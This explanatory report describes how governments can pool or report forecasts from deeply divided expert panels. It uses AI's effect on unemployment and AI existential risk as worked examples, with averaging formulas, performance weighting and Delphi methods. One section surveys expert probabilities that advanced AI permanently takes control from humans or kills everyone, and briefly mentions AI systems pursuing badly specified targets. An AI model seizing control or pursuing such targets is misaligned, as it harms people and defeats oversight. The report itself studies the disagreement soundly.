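# Making policy from a deeply divided expert panel: the methods and their record on AI questions

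## What a split panel is and why AI produces so many

A split panel is a group of experts whose answers to the same question fall into two or more clusters, with few answers in between. In a fictional example used throughout the rest of this report, a labour ministry asks 20 experts how many percentage points artificial intelligence will add to the unemployment rate by 2030. Twelve answer about 0.5 and eight answer about 8. If the country has 30 million workers, the twelve expect 150,000 more people out of work and the eight expect 2.4 million.

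Ministries convene panels when statistics can't answer a question because the event is in the future, nothing quite like it has happened before, or the available models contradict each other. Each member gives a forecast, a statement about the future definite enough to check later. A good forecast is often a probability, a number from 0 to 100% for how strongly the expert expects an event. A single outcome can't refute a 20% forecast, but over many such forecasts the events should happen about one time in five.

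Officials then tend to want one number. The mean of the 20 answers is (12 × 0.5 + 8 × 8) / 20 = 3.5 points, which nobody on the panel believes. The median, the middle answer when they are sorted by size, is 0.5. Twelve panelists hold that view, but it leaves out the other eight, and if three of the twelve changed sides, the median would jump to 8.

Another panel's answers might run from 2 to 5, with most of them near 3.5. Its mean is also 3.5, but here the mean describes the group fairly well. The member at 2 and the member at 5 probably agree on how AI affects jobs but differ over how strong the effect is. An empty middle usually reflects a deeper disagreement. The two clusters, or camps, may have entirely different views of how AI affects jobs. The twelve are the "sceptical" camp and the eight are the "concerned" camp. These names describe their forecasts and don't imply that either camp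 is right.

### Where a split comes from

Experts may disagree because they have different evidence or different beliefs about cause and effect. For example, Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, used the same formula as Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel to forecast AI's effect on total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They reached very different answers because they made different assumptions, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

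*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) shows how much inputs alone can change a result by running one model of the US economy on three sets of assumptions. In the "modest" set, AI can affect 20% of the economy's tasks by 2030 and people use it on 20% of that work, so AI touches 4% of all tasks. In the "extreme" set, the figures are 50% and 60%, so AI touches 30%. The modest set also assumes that AI works alone on half of what it touches and creates one new human task for every two it automates. The extreme set assumes that AI works alone on nine-tenths and creates no new tasks. Unemployment in 2030 is 3.8% without AI, 3.9% in the modest set and 11.9% in the extreme set. AI therefore adds 0.1 or 8.1 points, so the fictional panel's 0.5 and 8 are not exaggerated. A middle set, labelled "substantial", adds 0.8 points. The paper attaches no probabilities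 to any of the three.

Experts may also mean different things by the same words. Two members of the ministry's panel could both expect AI to destroy 2.4 million jobs. One counts every lost job and writes 8. The other remembers that official statistics count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, expects most of the 2.4 million to retire or give up, and writes 0.5. They expect the same future but have interpreted the question differently. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) contains a similar case. Acemoglu argues that the danger is "distorted intelligence", meaning systems that pursue badly specified targets, rather than superintelligence. Joshua Gans, also an economist, replies that Acemoglu's cases involve both, and that people who work on AI safety have always worried about this. The two do disagree about the remedy, since Acemoglu would confine AI to safe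 uses and Gans fears that this would stifle experimentation.

Values divide experts too. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises and find where opposing arguments differ. In one pair, OpenAI head Sam Altman and investor Ray Dalio both say AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread and whether displacement will correct itself, which are questions of cause and effect. But they also disagree about what is owed to people harmed by a change that benefits people on average, which a labour-force survey can't settle. Values can also bias forecasts, since an expert who thinks missing a jobs crisis is far worse than a false alarm may forecast more job losses without noticing the bias.

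The last source of division is who sits on the panel and what they stand to gain. If the ministry had invited twelve academic economists and eight people from AI companies, the split could just reflect who was invited. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts to rate the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Only 111 of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship programme. A different mailing list would have changed the size of each camp, which is a reason not to treat a twelve-to-eight split as a vote.

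Interests explain less of experts' disagreement than a cynic might expect, though. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that AI had had no significant effect on the US labour market, and that he did not expect it to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents the two views as in sharp tension, and their tones do conflict. But McCrory's forecast runs to mid-2027 and Amodei's to 2030, so both could come true.

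### What more study can cure

Further research can, in principle, resolve a split over evidence or causes. Koçak and colleagues make a similar distinction: new evidence updates forecasts and critical tests narrow causal disputes, while disagreements over definitions and values call for translation, reframing or negotiation. A split over meanings is the easiest to fix, because the ministry can reword its question and ask again. A split over values needs a political decision. If the split came from who was invited, the ministry needs a better list and declarations of interest, and further research by the same 20 people will not help.

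By this test, the AI disputes look fairly resolvable. In the podcast debates on jobs, Koçak and colleagues trace about 86% of the root disagreements to forecasts and causal beliefs, and under 7% to values. On existential risk, the figures are about 66% and 11%. However, speakers often leave their values unstated, and the language models had to infer more than 40% of the value premises. The method also cannot detect interests, because it covers only what people argue, not why.

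Korinek and colleagues present scenarios that diverge almost entirely after 2027. They point out that the muted labour-market data so far are equally consistent with AI's effects staying small and with the early stage of an upheaval. Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) likewise find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that effects on jobs and productivity are small so far, and that those on jobs are somewhat mixed. This largely explains why AI produces so many split panels. Today's data give neither camp a compelling reason to change its view, and data that would may arrive after the ministry has had to act.

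### The dispute over growth and jobs

Acemoglu's forecast is at the low end. In a July 2026 essay, which Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he estimates that AI may fully replace less than 5% of work over the next ten years. The high forecasts come from people who build AI or used to. Moll and Imas (2026) collect them in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*: 10–15% growth a year from Amodei, 30% or more from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and "economic doublings" in the 2030s from Sholto Douglas of Anthropic. Rich economies normally grow about 2% a year. Moll and Imas accept that AI's capabilities are already exploding, but they think 4–5% growth is a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, because capabilities take a long time to turn into output.

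*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the bunching of forecasts at the extremes largely to profession. AI researchers, it argues, expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work, and most economists do not. Profession cannot be the whole explanation, since the experts surveyed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would come.

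Growth models suggest another reason for split panels. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several in which AI automates the search for new ideas, so that growth feeds on itself. In some of them, the tasks that are hardest to improve limit overall growth. In another, growth runs away despite such bottlenecks, provided automation advances fast enough. If the outcome depends on whether a self-feeding process starts, experts who disagree about that will give very different forecasts.

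Experts with low forecasts do not always take a relaxed view of policy, and members of one profession do not always belong to the same camp. In July 2026, hundreds of economists called for immediate action on AI's economic impact, as ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reported.

### The dispute over catastrophe

The other dispute concerns the chance that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently takes control from humans. One camp puts it well under 1%, and the other at 20% or more. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50% (Irving (2026), *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, in *Time*). Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, says 99%. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives no figure but sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers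 (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, says 10–20%, which Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, calls unscientific and wrong (Shaw (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton warns Toast risk is 10-20% for humanity*). Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, puts the probability at effectively zero (Field, 2025).

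Some of these figures cover extinction and others any existential catastrophe, and most come without a date. Better-worded questions might bring estimates of 20% and 50% closer together, but they would hardly reconcile LeCun with Yampolskiy, whose arguments Koçak and colleagues compare. LeCun expects capabilities to arrive gradually and countermeasures to follow each breakthrough. Yampolskiy argues that permanent control would require software that stays free of bugs for a century or more, and that extinction allows no second attempt. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures.

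Superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts, also give low numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, for example, uses the label for people in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament, and for top performers on the website Good Judgment Open. When the institute brought the two sides of the risk dispute together for months of discussion, superforecasters made up most of the sceptical camp, and the two sides' views converged little.

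The wider profession may be less divided than its famous members. Field describes two clusters of opinion, AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent". But Field measured which beliefs go together, and beliefs can cluster this way even when many people hold moderate views. On whether future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, the average rating was 3.06 out of 5 with a standard deviation of 1.07, whereas a sample divided evenly between the two extremes would have a standard deviation of 2. Worry also extends beyond a fringe. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

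An official can see why the question matters without taking a side. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who says he does not know how worried to be, calculates that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

### A position between the camps

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan belong to neither side. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) sorts people by whether they take seriously AI's power to transform society and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Many AI chief executives accept only the first, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, according to the paper, while defenders of existing institutions accept only the second. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept both. They expect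 capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They want reformed institutions and a society better able to absorb shocks. When one side predicts that superintelligence will cure nearly all diseases and the other replies that clinical trials take years, they ask whether drug testing can become faster.

This is not the midpoint, which on the ministry's panel would be 3.5 points. It could be almost any number, depending on how fast firms reorganise. Two of the three had already argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) that it is hard to find a middle ground between their outlook and that of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress.

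Policy analysts call the ministry's position deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. The ministry still has to decide. Its officials first have to settle whether to average the 20 answers at all, and then record them so that a minister can see both camps. Next they find out which source produced the split and, where evidence might help, bring members of the two camps together to look for questions whose answers would change minds. Meanwhile they plan for several futures, choose a policy that does tolerably well whether unemployment rises by half a point or eight points, and write down in advance what they would have to observe before changing it.

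## When to average the experts and when not to

Pooling means combining several experts' forecasts into one by a formula. The simplest formula adds up the probabilities and divides by the number of experts:

simple average = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Its main rival is the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. An analyst converts each probability p into odds o = p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability:

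pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

Forecasters often call this "averaging the log odds", because averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer.

The choice of averaging method often hardly matters. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) combine forecasts of 30% and 80% and get 55% from the simple average and 57% from the geometric mean of odds. The choice matters a great deal when one of the forecasts is tiny. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives forecasts from two groups of 11 people who spent eight weeks discussing whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. At the end, the sceptics' median forecast was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. The simple average of these is about 10%, while the geometric mean of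 odds gives about 1.7%.

Suppose a government is considering a safety rule that would prevent the catastrophe for certain, at a cost of one-twentieth of the harm. The rule is worth having if the chance of catastrophe is above 5%. An official who uses the simple average adopts it, and one who uses the geometric mean of odds rejects it, even though both have the same evidence from the same experts.

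| Sceptical forecast | Concerned forecast | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 3% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 0.12% | 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.012% | 20% | 10.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.12% | 40% | 20.1% | 2.8% |

The top row uses superforecasters' and AI experts' forecasts of AI-caused extinction from the institute's 2022 tournament, as reported in 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. The last two rows vary the 0.12% and 20% forecasts. Making the sceptics' forecast ten times lower would barely change the simple average but would cut the geometric mean of odds by two-thirds. Doubling the concerned group's forecast would double the simple average, while the geometric mean of odds would still be under 3%.

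### Which formula fits a split panel

The right formula for combining experts' probabilities depends on how the experts arrived at them. Tammet and colleagues show that the simple average is correct when one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. The geometric mean of odds is correct when, for example, the experts are all reporting the same evidence. If they started from the same probability and have independent evidence, the analyst should multiply their odds and adjust for the shared starting point.

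*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which two experts with independent evidence both say 25%. If both started from 50%, each has found evidence against the event, and the combined probability should be 10%. If both started from 10%, each has found evidence for it, and the combined probability should be 50%. An official who sees only the two 25% estimates can't tell which combined probability is right.

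Camps with different theories of how AI works in the world look more like alternatives than independent evidence. The risk is about 0.12% if the sceptics' theory is right and about 20% if the concerned camp's is, which favours the simple average. Even *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, which recommends the geometric mean of odds as a default, makes an exception for models with mutually exclusive assumptions.

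The geometric mean of odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. By symmetry, each event should get a third. The geometric mean of odds gives each about 32.5%, so the total is only about 97%.

But the simple average can also fail badly. A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagined ten people estimating the chance that a lottery ticket wins. Nine say 1 in 100 million, and one says 1 in 10. The simple average is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. Another reader replied that the same ten answers could come from asking how likely someone is to catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine people guess from the length of the sequence. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every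 known variant of the Covid virus, and says 1 in 10. Here the nine should defer to the tenth. Any formula that uses only the estimates will give the same answer in both cases, because only the reasons behind them differ.

On past questions, the geometric mean of odds has done somewhat better than the simple average and the median, beating both in two large evaluations cited in *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*. But *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which pools repeated forecasts by an AI system, finds that the geometric mean does not consistently beat the simple average.

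The geometric mean of odds is especially hard to trust on extinction because it is sensitive to small differences between very low probabilities. The institute's research director says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. A sceptic may have no real basis for choosing 0.12% over 0.012%, yet the geometric mean of odds is 1.7% with the first figure and 0.5% with the second. If an official has to pool the two camps, the simple average of 10% is the better choice, but it assumes that each camp is equally likely to be right. Giving the sceptics nine-tenths of the weight lowers it to 2.1%, and giving the concerned camp nine-tenths raises it to 18%.

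### Averaging outcomes and averaging probabilities

The labour ministry, by contrast, asked its panel how much unemployment would rise. The mean answer, 3.5 points, matches neither camp's forecast, and the median, 0.5, reflects only the majority's view. The ministry could instead average the experts' probabilities and tell the minister that 40% of the panel expects a severe shock and 60% expects almost none.

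Averaging outcomes and averaging probabilities give different results even when experts give ranges. Suppose each sceptical expert thinks any rise between 0 and 1 point is equally likely, and each concerned expert thinks the same of any rise between 6 and 10 points. With weights of 60% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned experts, averaging outcomes gives a forecast that runs from 2.4 points (0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 6) to 4.6 points (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10). This range excludes every rise that either camp expects. Averaging probabilities gives a 60% chance of a rise between 0 and 1 point and a 40% chance of a rise between 6 and 10 points. Both forecasts have a mean of 3.5 points, but averaging outcomes puts the chance of a rise above 5 points at zero, while averaging probabilities puts it at 40%.

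Statisticians call the first operation averaging quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies. *Progress with Out of Sample Validation* (Cooke and Colson, 2015) treats this method separately from the weighted averages of probabilities discussed below. An official who receives a pooled range should ask which method the analyst used.

"40% of the panel expects a severe shock" does not mean "there is a 40% chance of a severe shock". The two match only if every expert is certain and deserves equal weight. If the sceptical 60% of experts gave a severe shock a 5% chance and the concerned 40% gave it a 70% chance, the pooled probability would be 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 70% = 31%.

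The mean outcome is good enough when harm rises in proportion to the quantity being forecast. If every extra unemployed person costs the state the same amount, 3.5 points gives the correct expected bill. But suppose the country's job centres can handle only 1.2 million extra claimants, a rise of 4 points. At 3.5 points there are 1.05 million extra claimants and the job centres cope. If the concerned camp is right, there are 2.4 million and the job centres turn away half of them. With a 40% chance of that outcome, the expected number turned away is 480,000, but a ministry that planned for the mean would expect none.

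Averaging inputs causes similar errors. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, AI affects 20% × 20% = 4% of tasks in the modest case and 50% × 60% = 30% in the extreme one. The average of these results is 17%, but averaging the inputs first gives 35% × 40% = 14%, based on assumptions that appear in neither scenario. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University, who has run many surveys of climate experts, has a firm rule against combining experts' distributions if they will feed a non-linear model, meaning one whose output is not proportional to its inputs (Morgan's slides, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*). It is safer to run each expert's own numbers through the model and compare the results.

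### The case for a single number

The best argument for averaging is that it works on questions whose answers can be checked. In the 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts on 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual forecaster's, which is roughly the difference between an average forecaster and one who beats five in six of the others.

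Part of this advantage is mathematically guaranteed. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* proves that the simple average of the forecasts never scores worse than the forecasters do on average, because squaring penalises one large error more than two errors of half the size. The proof does not cover the geometric mean of odds.

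Squared errors work the same way for quantities, even on a split panel. If unemployment rises by 0.5 points, the ministry's mean of 3.5 has a squared error of 9, while its panelists' squared errors average 22.5. If unemployment rises by 8 points, the figures are 20.25 and 33.75. So whichever camp is right, the mean does better on average than an expert drawn at random. But its forecast of the number of unemployed people would be off by 900,000 in one case and 1.35 million in the other. The guarantee is only that the mean's squared error won't exceed the panelists' average, and a ministry that has to hire staff and set budgets needs more than that.

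A different argument comes from Bayesian decision theory, in which a probability measures someone's belief. An official who adopts the safety rule acts as if the chance of catastrophe were above 5%, and one who rejects it acts as if it were below. An official who refuses to average the experts still has to choose, and the choice implies a probability, so it is better to state that probability and let others criticise it. Karger makes a similar point about public debate. Economists have surveyed forecasters about inflation and growth since the 1960s, and he thinks discussions of catastrophic risk need the same kind of reference point.

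This argument is correct, but it doesn't tell the official how much weight each camp deserves. David Keith, who worked with Morgan on the climate surveys, argued in a 1996 essay on when to combine expert judgments that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is right. Morgan chooses experts to cover every major school of thought, not to form a representative sample. If a ministry invites eight concerned experts to a panel of 20 to make sure it hears their case, it can't treat their share of the panel as evidence that they have a 40% chance of being right.

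Morgan prefers to show the range of the experts' judgments rather than combine them. He warns that if the experts rely on very different models, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's view. He also doubts that anyone has predictive expertise on some subjects, especially where the outcome depends on how people and societies behave, as AI's effect on jobs does.

The Bayesian can answer much of this objection by working backwards from the decision. If w is the weight on the concerned camp, the safety rule is worth having when 20w + 0.12(1 − w) is above 5, which means w is above about 25%. The official then only has to judge whether the concerned camp has at least a one-in-four chance of being right, rather than estimate the probability of catastrophe. A minister can see and challenge that judgment.

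### Weighting experts by track record

One way to set the weights is to test the experts. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method, the classical model, and published it in 1991. Cooke (2007) explains that experts disagree because the science is uncertain. The method aims to treat their judgments as scientific data, under rules anyone can inspect.

Besides the questions the ministry cares about, each expert answers about ten "seed" questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers, or will soon, but the expert doesn't. For each seed question, the expert gives three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the true answers should fall in the bins about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

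| True answers, out of 10 | Below the 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected on average | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert A | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The calibration score measures how well the observed shares match the expected ones. The analyst first computes r = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ), where N is the number of seed questions, sᵢ is the observed share of answers in each bin and pᵢ is the expected share. The score is the probability that an expert whose ranges were accurate would get an r at least this large by chance. The *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation*, from a study that used the method, describes it as a p-value. Expert A has an r of 1.5, which gives a score of 68%. Expert B has an r of 15 and a score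 of about 0.2%, because six of the ten answers fell outside B's ranges, which should have contained nine. This kind of overconfidence is common, and Morgan cites 21 studies, with more than 10,000 questions in all, in which people's ranges were consistently too narrow.

The second score, information, rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful. In the basic version of the method, which Hanea and Nane describe in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, the analyst multiplies each expert's two scores to set the weights. If A's information score is 1 and B's is 2, the products are 0.68 and 0.004, and A gets more than 99% of the weight. B's narrower ranges have little effect because the calibration scores differ by a factor of several hundred.

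The evidence for performance weights is fairly strong. Colson and Cooke compared them with equal weights in 33 professional studies, and performance weights did better in all but one. That comparison favours performance weights because it uses the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge them. When Colson and Cooke set the weights on most of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies. Hanea and Nane call the method fairly demanding. Newer systems for pooling AI forecasters use a similar idea. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), for example, learns the weights from each model's past forecasts.

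A further danger with a split panel is that ten seed questions can shift nearly all the weight to one expert, and so to one camp. This is reasonable if skill on the seed questions carries over to the main question. The ministry can ask its panel about recent changes in call-centre employment, but it can't ask seed questions about an economy that AI has already transformed, because no such economy has existed yet.

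### The 2022 tournament's results on AI

The tournament offers some evidence on whether skill carries over. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had answers, including four on AI benchmarks. Three were about the scores that language models would reach on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results.

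| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress on these benchmarks, and the superforecasters, who tend to be more sceptical about AI risk, underestimated it more. Pooling the two groups' forecasts would not have helped. For the Olympiad, their simple average is 5.5% and their geometric mean of odds is 4.5%. Averaging cancels errors on opposite sides of the truth, but not errors that everyone shares. On clean energy, both groups overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts.

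The forecasting record gives little reason to weight the concerned camp more heavily. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Such questions favour people who expect things to stay much as they are. The camps disagree about whether AI will break that pattern, so a good score on the 38 questions isn't much evidence for either side.

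The institute also found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their forecasts of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Weighting the participants by accuracy would therefore probably have made little difference to the pooled estimate of catastrophic risk. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030 and may show whether accuracy over five to eight years is a better guide.

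### When averaging is safe

Averaging is safe when the answers form a single cluster, the experts' errors are likely to fall on both sides of the truth, and harm rises roughly in proportion to the quantity being forecast. A panel on next quarter's unemployment rate would usually meet these conditions. The ministry's panel on AI and unemployment in 2030 does not, because its answers form two clusters and the job centres have a fixed capacity, so harm would not rise in proportion to unemployment.

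Officials who are unsure whether to average can make the decision once with each camp's forecast. If the same policy comes out best both times, averaging can do little harm, though it also adds little. If the policies differ, officials should not let a formula choose between them. On the safety rule, the camps' forecasts fall on opposite sides of the 5% threshold, so the minister should see both forecasts and know that the rule becomes worth its cost when the concerned camp is given 25% of the weight.

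## Collecting and reporting views so that the split stays visible

A minister can weigh two camps' forecasts only if both camps were on the panel, everyone answered the same question, and the write-up kept their answers separate. Officials can obscure the split at any of these stages, usually unintentionally.

### Choosing the panel

Officials in a hurry tend to invite people they already know. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) gave the British government high-quality advice very quickly during the pandemic, but it recruited through existing networks and had no systematic way to ensure enough breadth of expertise.

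A ministry can do better if officials use a written rule to list everyone eligible, known as a sampling frame, before anyone suggests names. The rule might cover everyone who has published on AI and employment in the past three years, plus relevant staff at AI companies, trade unions and statistical offices. Suppose the labour ministry lists 600 people and asks them all one question about unemployment in 2030. Of the 200 who reply, 180 forecast a small rise and 20 a large one.

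If the ministry drew its 20 panelists at random from the 200, the concerned camp would get two seats on average, and about one time in nine it would get none. Two people can't cover all of a camp's arguments. So the ministry reserves eight seats for the concerned camp and 12 for the sceptics, and draws at random within each camp.

It then has to publish both ratios, 180 to 20 among survey respondents and 12 to 8 on the panel. A report that gave only the panel's ratio would create false balance, because a view held by 10% of respondents would appear to be held by 40% of the field. The survey ratio may also be skewed if people who worry about AI were more likely to reply.

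The ministry could also publish each member's employer, funders and shares in AI companies. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a set of rules for an expert report that governments commissioned, requires openness about contributors' interests. Excluding everyone with an interest would be a mistake, because leading AI companies have internal systems more capable than those the public can use, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It is better to include company staff and check whether the split remains without them. If three of the eight concerned experts work for AI companies, removing them leaves 12 against five, still two clusters.

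### Asking the questions

Nobody can check the answers to the ministry's original question, how many points AI will add to unemployment by 2030, because nobody will observe a 2030 without AI. A better question is "What will the average unemployment rate be in 2030, according to the first annual figure from the national labour-force survey?" The date, the source and the choice of the first published figure are its resolution criteria, the rules for deciding which answer was right. A second question about the share of adults in work would reflect people who retire early or stop looking. If unemployment is 4% now, the sceptical camp might forecast a rate of about 4.5% and the concerned camp about 12%.

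Each expert answers privately and in writing before the panel meets, so that nobody adjusts their forecast to match a famous colleague's. They give the values they think the rate has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, and their reasons. They also give the chance that the rate will pass 8%, the level at which the ministry's job centres run out of capacity. Officials circulate the answers and reasons without names, and the panel discusses them. Everyone then answers again in private and explains any change. The ministry keeps both sets of answers so that it can give more weight to forecasts that changed because of a new argument than to those that changed for no stated reason.

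The form should have separate questions about values. The ministry might ask, "If there were a 30% chance that unemployment would pass 8%, should the state pay for extra job-centre capacity now?" Because the question fixes the probability, a sceptic and a concerned expert can give the same answer. If 17 of the 20 say yes, the camps disagree mostly about the forecast. The minister may still overrule all 20, because experts have no special authority on this question.

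### The Delphi method and the Policy Delphi

The Delphi method is the best-known procedure of this kind. Experts fill in anonymous questionnaires over several rounds. After each round, they see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The usual aim is a consensus or a single forecast.

That aim causes trouble on a split panel. Suppose the organiser reports the first-round median, 4.5%, and asks people far from it to reconsider. Three concerned experts drop from 12% to 7%, so the panel's mean falls from 7.5% to 6.75% and the gap between the camps starts to fill. The final figures don't show whether the three heard a good argument or only disliked being outliers. If they heard a good argument, the panel has learned something. Otherwise, the organiser has lost information and produced a middle estimate that nobody's evidence supports.

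Murray Turoff proposed a variant in 1970, the Policy Delphi, for policy questions that have no single correct answer. It is meant to bring out opposing positions and the assumptions behind them. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues used it in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) to study how Europe should govern AI. They tested their questions at a round table in Brussels, then in April 2024 invited 203 experts from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, including 12 who answered both, for a total of 29 experts.

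In the first round, participants rated how likely and how desirable statements about the future were, each on a five-point scale. Each question had a box for reasons. The second round focused on particular policies. Ojanen and colleagues departed from usual practice by admitting new people to the second round and describing the first round's findings only in general terms. They did this because they wanted a wide range of options and did not want participants to conform to the group.

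Eighty-six per cent of respondents thought it desirable to have robust global AI governance in place by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought it likely. Eighty-one per cent thought it likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up, and 86% called that undesirable. Ojanen and colleagues call this the desirability–probability gap. An official who asked only which policies the experts favoured would have missed their doubts about whether those policies would be put in place.

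The reasons in participants' comments were as useful as their ratings because they revealed a division that the numbers alone would have hidden. Participants gave similar numerical ratings of AI's risks, but some were thinking of harms in the near to medium term and others of long-term threats to human existence.

Only 14% of the people invited to the study took part. Eighty per cent of the second-round respondents rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation, but only one of the 19 came from industry. Just 12 people answered both rounds, so the study provides little evidence about whether anyone changed their mind. The forecasts can't be scored because they use words like "robust" without resolution criteria.

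Its measure of consensus is also poor at detecting split panels, because it can give them the same result as panels whose answers are evenly spread. Ojanen and colleagues found the pair of neighbouring points on the five-point scale with the most answers, and recorded at least low consensus if that pair held more than 60% of them. If 12 of 20 people choose "very unlikely" and eight choose "very likely", the top pair holds exactly 60%, so the result is "none". If the 20 spread themselves evenly over the scale, the top pair holds 40%, and the result is also "none". An official should ask to see the full spread of answers.

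### Ways of reporting a split

The most informative format is a separate distribution for each camp. The table uses this format for the ministry's panel, with views averaged within each camp. The bottom row pools all 20 experts with equal weight.

| Unemployment rate in 2030 | Below 5% | 5% to 8% | Above 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical camp (12 experts) | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Concerned camp (8 experts) | 10% | 20% | 70% |
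| Whole panel | 52% | 17% | 31% |

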